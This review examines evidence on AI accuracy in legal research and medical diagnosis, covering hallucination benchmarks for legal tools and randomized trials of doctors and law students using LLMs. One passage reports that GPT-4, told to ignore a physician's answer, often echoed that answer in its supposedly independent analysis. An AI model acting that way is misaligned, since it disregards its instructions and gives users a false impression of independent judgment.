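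The largest group, 80 questions, covered general legal research, including bar exam practice questions. Another 70 depended on place or date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals region of four states, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise, including a request for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels.

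The researchers first graded every answer by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, but an accurate answer counted as correct even if it was incomplete. They then checked the sources of the correct answers. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognized the right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

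An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as accurate if it was correct and grounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete. The last column of this table leaves out the incomplete answers:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
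| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points for Lexis+ AI's 17% and six to seven for Westlaw's 33%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between them.

GPT-4, included for comparison, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The paper concludes that the legal tools hallucinate less than GPT-4, but this is clearly true only of Lexis+ AI. When the researchers counted only direct responses, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Those two tools hallucinated less often partly because they answered less often. The test was also hard on GPT-4, which had no search tool and was instructed not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". This makes the result for Westlaw's tool look worse, since that tool apparently ran on GPT-4 and could search the whole Westlaw library.

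The grading seems to have been reliable. A second grader, who hadn't seen the first marks, graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the first on 85% of them (a kappa of 0.77). The NYU physicians agreed far less on medical answers, probably because scoring quality is more subjective than sorting answers into three categories by written rules.

A fairer complaint is that the questions were harder than those a typical lawyer asks. The researchers accept this, but say they were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, as the companies claimed, not estimating how often lawyers meet hallucinations in daily work. A rate of one in six is enough to show that it hadn't. The tools did best on the trick questions, which had false premises, so leaving those out would have made the results slightly worse.

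### A real case that doesn't support the answer

A lawyer could follow the link in one Lexis+ AI answer and still be misled. The answer was that a newly signed Missouri law made unauthorized sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanor, and it included a link to *Byrd v. State*.

The link leads to a real decision, *Byrd*, which Missouri's highest court issued in 2023. A lawyer who searches the opinion for "camping" will find the court describing the provision in question, but later in the opinion the court strikes down the law. A lawyer who stopped at the description might advise a homeless client to plead guilty to an offence that no longer existed. Looking up *Byrd* in a citator probably wouldn't help, because no court had overturned it. The lawyer would have to read the opinion to the end or look up the statute separately.

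The citation is misgrounded in the ordinary sense, but the researchers would have scored this answer as incorrect because they checked grounding only when the statement was right. A true statement with a useless citation is less dangerous to the client, but the lawyer still has to find a proper authority before relying on the statement in court.

Sometimes the source supports a general rule, but the answer misapplies it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days in a federal civil case involving the Department of Veterans Affairs. An answer that says yes can cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who read the answer on day 40 would wrongly conclude that it was too late to appeal.

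A lawyer would spot other errors without looking anything up. In one answer from Westlaw's tool, the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. More often, the tool gave the opposite of what a court had held. For example, the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that a bank that takes back the collateral for a fraudulent loan has not yet had any part of its money returned, but the tool cited the case for the opposite rule.

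Software may take over some of this checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested whether AI agents could find faulty citations in short excerpts from legal briefs. One agent found more than ten citation typos in briefs that lawyers had written before LLMs existed. But the agents were still unreliable, and real briefs are much longer than the excerpts. The researchers also planted some of the errors, so an agent that scores well on the test might still miss the mistakes that occur in practice.

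### The dispute over Westlaw

The first version of the Stanford study, released in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. It compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters's how-to guides, templates and articles. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) called this "by no means a fair comparison" and noted that the study defined hallucination more broadly than some people do.

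The researchers had asked Thomson Reuters three times for access to the Westlaw tool, and the company had refused. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reports that the product wasn't yet generally available. Soon after the study came out, Thomson Reuters granted access, and the researchers put their questions to the tool between 23 and 27 May.

The critics were right that Ask Practical Law AI, the guides-only product, had made Thomson Reuters look unhelpful. Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many accurate answers. But it also hallucinated about twice as often, and LawSites wrote that Westlaw's tool "did not fare well".

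Thomson Reuters responded to the first version of the study with a statement, reprinted in infoDOCKET's *New Findings* (2024), that it was committed to research and to working with partners on safe and trusted AI. Pfeifer, of LexisNexis, complained that the Stanford group hadn't contacted the company. He said LexisNexis's own analysis suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination" but gave no figure. He also acknowledged several of the problems the study described.

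LexisNexis then used the same study in its advertising, announcing that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product. That product was Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI's accuracy rate was about one and a half times that of Westlaw's tool.

### Old figures still in use

The tested versions are out of date. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just as the researchers finished testing the first, and said the new version fixed many of the problems they had found. By October 2026 the company was selling a successor, Lexis+ with Protégé, as a source of "verified" legal work, according to Legal Futures' *As lawyers face AI switching overload* (2026). GPT-4 is also several generations old.

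People still quote these figures as if they were current. LLRX (2026), a site for law librarians, relied on them in April. *Rupp Pfalzgraf Cuts Motion Prep by 75% Using Lexis+ AI* (Blake, 2026) attributes them to "a 2025 Stanford RegLab study", but 2025 is when the journal published the article, a year after the tests. Even *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that commercial legal tools "still hallucinate" on 17 to 33 percent of queries.

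They may have had nothing newer to cite, since nobody seems to have published an independent test of either company's current research product. Testing is also laborious. The Stanford group had to paste in every question by hand because LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated queries. The current products very likely make fewer errors, because the underlying models have improved so much, but no public evidence shows how many fewer.

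### A comparison with working lawyers

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published *VLAIR* in October 2025. The report compared AI products with lawyers on the same questions, which the Stanford study did not do. Large American law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Hastings, supplied 200 research questions of the kind they meet in practice, with reference answers. Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and to three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage.

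Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, citing valid and relevant sources (which Vals AI calls authoritativeness) for 40%, and being clear enough to pass on to a colleague or client for 10%.

The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, while human lawyers got 71%. These are average marks with partial credit, so 80% doesn't mean that four in five AI answers were entirely right. On sources, the legal products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT. Sources count for 40% of the overall score, so this adds 2.4 points, which is most of the legal products' small overall lead.

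The human score came from lawyers at one American firm. They had two weeks and could use any research tool without generative AI. Like the AI products, they got only the written question and couldn't ask for clarification, as many lawyers would do first. They also tended to write short answers, which Vals AI thinks cost them marks when the reference answer listed several elements. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products. A partner might prefer a brief, correct answer to a complete one three times as long, so the 9-point gap in accuracy probably overstates how much worse the lawyers were.

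Some of the report's figures are hard to reconcile. According to the report, the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Those margins would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall, but the total scores were 69% for the lawyers and 74% to 78% for the AI products, a gap of only 5 to 9 points. Perhaps the 31 points came from comparing the lawyers with the best AI answer to each question, which would overstate the AI products' advantage because no user knows in advance which product will do best.

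The lawyers and every AI product except ChatGPT did worse on questions that involved the law of more than one state. Scores on those 14 questions were 14 points lower on average. On one that required a survey of all 50 states, Counsel Stack timed out, Alexi summarized a secondary source, and the lawyers and ChatGPT got the substance right but cited only a handful of public sources. ChatGPT also had better sources than the legal products on questions that needed the latest information, because it could search the open web.

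Westlaw and Lexis aren't in the results. Vals AI invited the most widely used research vendors, but some that had signed up for legal research in an earlier study chose not to take part in this one. The study's terms also let any company withdraw its product before publication. A company that expects a poor result can therefore keep it private, so the published scores probably come from companies that were more confident in their products. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is also its customer.

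### Whether sources count

In the Vals AI study, whether a specialized tool beat a general-purpose model depended largely on whether the graders scored sources. Similarly, OpenEvidence lost to general-purpose models in the study that ignored citations and beat them in the one that scored sources, though in the second study it also led on accuracy.

A gap in sources matters more to a lawyer than to a doctor. A doctor can treat a patient correctly with the right dose even if the reference is weak, but a lawyer can't put the right rule in a brief without usable authority, and finding it may take longer than asking the question did. The advantage of the legal products may also be shrinking. Vals AI expected this because general-purpose models were getting better at long searches during the study. Their makers can also now connect them to free databases of court decisions.

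### Complete answers are much rarer

Drozdov and colleagues, who also work at Vals AI, tested that combination in 2026. They gave 13 general-purpose models a web search tool and access to CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. Practicing attorneys had written 413 research questions, each with a list of points that a correct answer must contain, nine on average. An answer passed only if it contained every point on the list and all its links led to the authorities it named.

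Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with answers that passed on 42.9% of the questions. GPT-5.5 passed on 40.0%, and the weakest model on 12.6%. With partial credit, Claude scored 85.4%. Drozdov and colleagues consider the pass rate the right measure for legal work, because a missed exception can reverse a conclusion. That is true if a lawyer forwards the answer unread, but an answer with most of the right authorities is still quite useful as a first draft, and it cost about $3.

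The 42.9% is not directly comparable with Lexis+ AI's 65% two years earlier, because this test fails an answer for one missing element and the Stanford tests did not. A response that stated the right filing deadline but left out an exception for minors could have passed in the Stanford tests and failed here.

Many of the failures were serious. The models missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, such as the central conclusion, on 29.5% of questions. In only 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed because of a bad link. So the main weakness of current models with search tools is that they state the law incompletely or incorrectly, and faulty citations are a smaller problem than the 2024 results might suggest. This is closer to the medical findings, where omissions made up most of the severe errors.

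The models did worse on questions that required them to reconcile conflicting authorities, passing 20.4% of these compared with 29.9% of the others. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were about average in difficulty, which is encouraging because outdated law caused many of the errors in earlier tools. The average pass rate across all the models ranged from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law.

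The models did far worse without their tools. Claude's pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and every model with tools beat every model without them. In medicine, by contrast, retrieval often added little or nothing on textbook questions. A lawyer who asks a chatbot with its search turned off gets much weaker answers, even if the prose looks the same. But more searching didn't help by itself. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and passed on 15.5%, while Claude averaged 29 and passed on 42.9%.

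Another LLM, GPT-5.4, graded all these answers. In a trial on 45 responses, its pass-or-fail verdict matched the majority view of three attorneys 86.7% of the time, close to the attorneys' own rate of 87.9%. It seems a reasonable substitute for a human grader. But the attorneys disagreed with one another on roughly one answer in eight, so the exact scores are less certain than the ranking. There is also no lawyer's score for comparison, and few practicing lawyers would meet all nine of a colleague's criteria every time.

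### Harvey's test of AI-written briefs

Litigators also write briefs, which have to argue for one side. A model can get all the law right and still argue badly. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, published a test of AI-written briefs in 2026. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, and relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

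A model drafting a brief for a supplier sued over a late delivery might admit that the goods were late and argue only about the damages, even though the contract arguably set no firm date. Every case in the brief could be real and accurately described, but the opposing side would accept the admission, and the supplier might not be able to take it back. Leaving out an argument can do as much harm, because appeal courts often refuse to consider a point that a party didn't raise earlier.

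Hicks doesn't say how often these errors occur. Whether a concession was needless is also partly a matter of judgment, since lawyers sometimes give up a weak point to seem more credible on a strong one. A grader who sees only the court papers may not be able to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice.

Harvey has an interest in what such tests find, because evidence that general-purpose models make subtle legal mistakes on their own helps it sell a specialized product. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that the company raised $550 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion and has more than 3,000 customers. Harvey's *Release Notes* describe its own case-law source and a connection to LexisNexis, which it recommends for fuller coverage. This interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and outsiders can check at least the underlying cases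 because Harvey built the test from public court records. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, the non-profit that supplied those records, and it has a milder interest in showing that tests like this are useful.

The choice of problems can matter more than the grading. In March, Harvey introduced a set of case-law research problems that leading models couldn't solve even with web search (Toulme, 2026, *Introducing BigLaw Bench*). The set is useful for tracking progress, but a low score on it shows very little about how well a model answers everyday questions, because Harvey picked the problems for their difficulty. The set may also be unfair to the models Harvey used to select the problems, since it was built from problems those models had failed.

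A wider set of tasks, the Legal Agent Benchmark, followed in May. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes the same all-or-nothing scoring that Drozdov and colleagues use, applied to longer legal tasks. Harvey released the benchmark as open source, so anyone can inspect it, but developers can also train on it. Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, therefore runs a version with 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas, which it presented in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Keeping the tasks private makes it less likely that models have been trained on them, but Harvey's team wrote these tasks too.

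## Randomized trials of doctors and law students working with AI

An advisor's score on a set of cases isn't enough to predict how well a doctor or lawyer will do with its help. The result also depends on what the user types in, which suggestions they accept, and whether they stick to a correct answer when the advisor gives a wrong one.

Suppose that a doctor working alone gets 70% of a set of cases right and an advisor gets 90%. Both are right in 65% of the cases, only the advisor in 25%, only the doctor in 5%, and neither in the remaining 5%. If the doctor keeps every answer the advisor agrees with, the doctor's accuracy with the advisor is

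65% + 25% × a + 5% × k

Here *a* is how often the doctor accepts the advice when only the advisor is right, and *k* is how often the doctor keeps the original answer when only the doctor is right. A doctor who always follows the advisor scores 90%, and one who always knows whom to believe scores 95%. If *a* and *k* are both 0.6, the doctor scores 83% with the advisor's help, better than the doctor alone but worse than the advisor alone.

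To measure how access to AI affects performance, researchers randomly assign who may use it, give everyone the same cases, and have graders mark the answers without knowing which group they came from. Random assignment matters because doctors who choose to use AI may differ in skill from those who don't. In a weaker design, the same people answer first alone and then with AI, so some of the gain may come from having a second look.

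### Doctors with GPT-4 in 2023

This research starts with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial run in late 2023 with 50 American physicians, about half of them still in training. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use ordinary resources such as UpToDate and Google, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The cases described real patients and had never been made public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The researchers also replaced phrases that would have given a diagnosis away, such as "livedo reticularis", which became a purple, red, lacy rash.

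For each case, the physicians earned points for naming three possible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each one, choosing a final diagnosis and proposing up to three next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The physicians with GPT-4 weren't significantly faster.

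GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the doctors who used it scored lower. They may have ignored good advice, or they may have prompted the model less well. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians got no training, and 14 of the 50 had used an LLM once at most. The scoring may also have favored the model, because an LLM can list every finding for and against a diagnosis in seconds, while a hurried doctor may leave out whatever seems obvious. The 92% comes from only 18 answers, three for each case, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over the physicians without it ran from 2 to 30 points.

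A trial of treatment decisions from the same period had a better result with the same model. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) gave 92 physicians five cases that involved choosing tests and treatments. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case, so some of the gain may have come from the physicians thinking longer. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it.

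### Newer models and changed workflows

Several of Goh's co-authors then changed how the doctor and the model worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the six cases with 70 physicians. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions but no extra training. GPT-4 analyzed the case first in one group, while in the other the physicians answered first, pasted in their answers and could then revise them. GPT-4 could also compare the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticize each set.

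In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians from 28 hospitals to diagnose five cases each, using internet search either alone or with RaDaR, an LLM they had trained on published and synthetic cases of rare diseases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students worked on three cases with or without GPT-4o.

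Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the weaker design. Dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer and citations from a RAG tool called CORA and could change their own answers.

| Study | Participants | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
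| Everett and colleagues | 70 physicians | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Chen and colleagues | 76 physicians | 28% | 49% | – |
| *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* | 68 students | 32% | 78% | Below 78% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | 71% | 83% | About 88% |

Only the first two rows use the same cases and scoring, but the first shows medians and the second shows means. CORA's 88% was calculated from the published counts.

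The gap between assisted doctors and the model alone has narrowed but not reliably closed. In Everett's trial, physicians who used GPT-4 did not score significantly lower than GPT-4 alone, but the researchers scored only 30 answers from the model alone, so they could easily have missed a real gap of several points. The rheumatology students beat GPT-4o, but the trial had only three cases, so the model's score depends heavily on which three the researchers picked. CORA scored about five points higher than the physicians who saw its answers, and in *First, do NOHARM*, physicians with GPT-5.4 still scored below the leading models alone.

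Everett and colleagues credit their workflow for the improvement since Goh's trial. The group in which GPT-4 answered first scored ten points above the 75% baseline. This is good evidence that GPT-4 and the workflow together helped, because the baseline comes from the other group's answers before they had seen any AI. But no group used GPT-4 without the workflow, and these physicians had more experience with LLMs than Goh's, so either the workflow or the experience could explain why they did better.

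The format of the advice seems to matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology experiment, a standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5. Neither gain was statistically significant, although physicians who received advice did better overall than those who didn't.

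Everett's trial also showed that a second opinion from GPT-4 may not be independent if the model has seen the physician's answer. In a sample of 29 cases where the physician had answered first, GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 cases where GPT-4 had answered first. GPT-4 had instructions to ignore the physician's answer, but apparently it often didn't. It is still sensible for doctors to write down a plan before consulting an advisor, but those who want an independent opinion should wait until the model has answered before pasting the plan in.

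### How doctors used right and wrong advice

Chanda's counts help explain why doctors can do worse than the AI tool they are using. In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these (64%). In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physicians kept their answer in 31 (65%). Physicians who always judged correctly when to trust CORA would have scored 94%.

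The physicians therefore missed 61 chances to correct a mistake by not taking CORA's good advice, and gave up 17 right answers by following its bad advice. In this study, they lost more than three times as many correct answers through too little trust as through too much. Too much trust could still be worse for patients, because abandoning one correct diagnosis could do more harm than missing several improvements.

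The physicians rated whether each source supported CORA's answer. When they thought at least one did, they accepted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But when the advice was wrong, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions if they thought a source supported CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if they thought none did. The cause is uncertain, since a physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources generously. Still, the pattern is a concern for any tool that produces misgrounded citations, because a citation can make a doctor more confident in a false statement.

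Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with confidence. Physicians using RaDaR reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 27.1% for physicians who only searched the internet. Combined with the accuracy results, these figures imply that in 100 cases the internet group would make about 72 errors, 20 of them with high confidence, while the RaDaR group would make about 51 errors, 33 of them with high confidence. Confident errors are more dangerous because a doctor who feels unsure is more likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

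All these studies used written questions or cases rather than patients, so the AI again had the advantage of facts that someone else had gathered. But a doctor in a clinic can re-examine the patient after reading the advice, which nobody in these trials could do.

### Law students with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of LLM assistance in legal analysis, run in the summer of 2023. Sixty students at the University of Minnesota completed four tasks of the kind junior lawyers do, with GPT-4 use assigned at random. Unlike Goh's physicians, the students first received several hours of training in using it. The graders didn't know which work involved AI.

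| Task | Change in grade (4.0 scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −12% |

AI saved a lot of time but changed the quality of the work only slightly. Even the contract's grade rose by less than the gap between a B+ and an A−, which is 0.3 or 0.4 points on a typical American grading scale. The client memo, the task closest to asking an advisor what the law is, had the smallest time saving and a slightly lower grade.

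On tasks where GPT-4 improved the quality of students' work, it helped weaker students most. Fast and slow students saved about the same amount of time. Without knowing their grades, the students correctly guessed which tasks GPT-4 had helped with most.

*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) had already found a stronger version of this leveling in law school exams. Students near the bottom of the class improved a lot with GPT-4, while those at the top did worse. GPT-4 alone, given a carefully designed prompt, outscored the average student who had access to it, much as it later outscored Goh's physicians. The exam study is weaker evidence than the later trial because its methods made it harder to separate the effect of GPT-4 from other differences between the groups.

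### A legal research tool and a reasoning model

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of AI. One was the 2024 version of Vincent AI, a RAG tool that searches legal sources. The other was o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI and Vincent's owner provided free access but no funding.

Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, writes that the original manuscript covered 127 students from two law schools. Each completed two tasks without AI, two with Vincent and two with o1-preview. The six tasks included writing to a client, analyzing a complaint and drafting a non-disclosure agreement.

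According to LawNext's 2025 coverage of the manuscript, both tools improved overall quality on four of the six tasks, by 8% to 15% with Vincent and 10% to 28% with o1-preview. Students also finished five of the tasks sooner, by 14% to 37% with Vincent and 12% to 28% with o1-preview. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, although GPT-4 had helped most with a contract in the 2023 trial. The benefit may depend as much on the particular assignment as on the type of work.

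"Quality" here covered accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, and the gains were mainly in the last three. o1-preview also improved the analysis in three tasks. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. The clear exception was o1-preview on the complaint, where the students analyzed a single document they had been given. A supervising partner would still have to check the law in a clearer memo just as carefully.

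The published article also reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the tasks, and the manuscript reports gains of up to 140% with o1-preview. But work that is 28% better and takes 28% less time yields only 78% more quality per hour (1.28/0.72 ≈ 1.78). The 140% figure may come from averaging each student's own ratio of quality to time, because a few very fast students could raise that average a lot.

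The students' work contained 3 hallucinations with Vincent and 11 with o1-preview. According to an earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students without AI produced roughly as many as those with Vincent. If everyone finished, students completed about 254 assignments with each tool, or roughly one hallucination per 85 assignments with Vincent and one per 23 with o1-preview. This fits the idea that searching a legal library helps prevent hallucinations, but the numbers are small. If the tools were equally prone to hallucination, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

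These rates are far below those in the Stanford tests of legal research tools, but the two aren't comparable because these students could correct or delete false statements before handing in their work.

### Learning with AI and revising with it

Lawyers also worry that relying on AI will leave juniors with a poor understanding of the law. In fall 2025, Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues tested whether this happens in the short term with about 100 students. He explained the design in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview. The researchers had predicted that students who used AI to digest legal materials would do worse when they later had to work without it.

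Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author had commented on a draft of the paper, describes the four stages. The students first had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar area of property law and write a memo setting out the rule, half of them using Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the students then answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources. Next, they had up to an hour to write a second memo applying the rule to a new client's problem, again without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

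The students who had used Gemini early wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and finished them sooner. Contrary to the prediction, they also did better on the second memo, which they wrote without AI. This advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first memo. Schwarcz's explanation is that Gemini had helped the students understand the rule.

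A simpler possible explanation is that the students who had used Gemini were working from better notes, since everyone could consult their first memo while writing the second. Adjusting for the quality of the first memo can't separate the effect of better notes from that of better understanding. The closed-book questions are a more direct test of what the students had learned. Early use of AI didn't lower comprehension on those questions, which is reassuring but a more modest finding than an improvement in legal reasoning.

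In the revision stage, weak memos tended to improve and strong ones often got slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with little time accepted AI edits that subtly changed what their memos meant. Replacing "may" with "must" in a legal memo can turn a permission into a duty, and a writer who still has the intended meaning in mind can easily miss the change. Many lawyers will most want to use AI when they are tired or close to a deadline, but he advises against using it then.

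Some of this pattern could appear even if Gemini had no effect. A memo that gets a very high mark usually owes some of it to luck in the writing or grading, and a second attempt tends to score closer to the average. The trial had no group that revised without AI, so it is unclear how much of the pattern this explains. The advice about fatigue is sensible, but the trial is weak evidence that AI editing harms good writing.

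The experiment took about three hours, so it couldn't measure how years of using AI affect a lawyer's skills. Schwarcz still considers harm to those skills a serious risk and is wary of first-year students using AI too early.

### Students, lawyers and graders

Practicing lawyers could gain more or less from AI than these students did. GPT-4 helped weaker students most, which suggests that experienced lawyers have less to gain in quality. But they should also be quicker to notice wrong answers and better at choosing which parts of a job to give to AI. The students mostly worked on unfamiliar problems from materials the researchers had chosen, while a practicing lawyer often knows the field, the client and the judge.

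Graders can also judge only the written work. A contract clause may look fine until the parties have a dispute years later, and a grader can't tell whether a letter would have persuaded its recipient. The physicians in Goh's trial earned points for proposing the right test, but no patient took it and nobody had to act on the result.

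## Experiments that plant errors in the advice

An advisor that is usually right gives researchers few chances to see how doctors react to wrong advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the dermatology tool CORA was wrong in only 92 of 736 decisions, and in 44 of those the physician had been wrong too. Some researchers therefore insert errors into the advice on some cases, choose at random which professionals see the errors, and compare them with others who got sound advice on the same cases.

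Because researchers choose how often the advice is wrong and how obvious the mistakes are, these experiments can show what tends to happen when advice is bad, but not how often an advisor misleads doctors in practice.

### Trained physicians and flawed advice from GPT-4o

Ihsan Qazi, of Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues describe a trial of this kind in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They ran it in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could read GPT-4o's recommendations and use ordinary references if they wished.

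The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations shown to 22 randomly chosen physicians. The trial's clinical registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Another registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists the scoring rules, which closely resemble those of Goh's trial and give points for the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

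Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference in the preprint was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The final diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half the recommendations in the second group were sound. Suppose that group did as well as the error-free group on its three clean cases. Its average on the flawed cases, *x*, then follows from

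(84.9 + x) / 2 = 73.3

which gives about 62%, a drop of 23 points. The same calculation for the final diagnosis also gives 62% (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), so these physicians would have named the right disease in about nine cases out of ten with sound advice and six out of ten with flawed advice. The adjusted differences imply somewhat lower figures, of 57% for the overall score and 54% for the final diagnosis.

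The assumption about the clean cases may be wrong, because a physician who caught one planted error may have trusted the remaining advice less, including the good advice. If so, physicians scored lower than assumed on the clean cases and above 62% on the flawed ones.

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The planted errors can't have misled the other 30%, so the 23-point drop must have come from those who did consult it, whose scores would have fallen by about 33 points on average. Scores also varied more in the group with flawed advice (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), possibly because some physicians spotted an error and scored as usual while others based their whole answer on it.

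The training clearly didn't make the physicians immune. It may still have helped, but there was no untrained group to compare them with.

### When imperfect advice is worth having

Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether AI helped or hurt these physicians overall. If they would have scored 62% alone, the 23-point gap between the groups came entirely from sound advice raising scores; if they would have scored 85%, it came entirely from the planted errors lowering them. Goh's American physicians scored 74% without AI on a similar scale, but on different cases. Trials that compare access with no access, such as *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, measure the overall effect of AI but not the effect of a wrong answer.

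*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline. The review reports that wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline, and that correct ones raised the probability of a right decision tenfold. The tenfold figure must refer to the odds, unless the professionals were right less than 10% of the time without help.

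Whether advice pays depends on four quantities. Let *H* be the doctor's accuracy alone, *A* the doctor's accuracy when the advice is right, *B* the doctor's accuracy when it is wrong, and *p* the share of cases in which it is right. With the advisor, the doctor's overall accuracy is pA + (1 − p)B. This is higher than *H* when

p > (H − B) / (A − B)

In an invented example, a doctor is right in 75% of cases alone, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. The advice then improves the doctor's accuracy only if it is right more than 57% of the time (20/35). Because this is well below the doctor's own 75%, an advisor less accurate than the doctor can still be useful, provided that the doctor rejects enough of its mistakes.

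Now suppose the advisor is right in 90% of cases. Over 1,000 cases, the doctor's correct decisions would be as follows:

| | Advice right (900 cases) | Advice wrong (100 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 675 | 75 | 750 |
| Doctor with advisor | 810 | 55 | 865 |

Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 86.5%, but at least 20 patients get a wrong decision because of the advisor, and a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss them.

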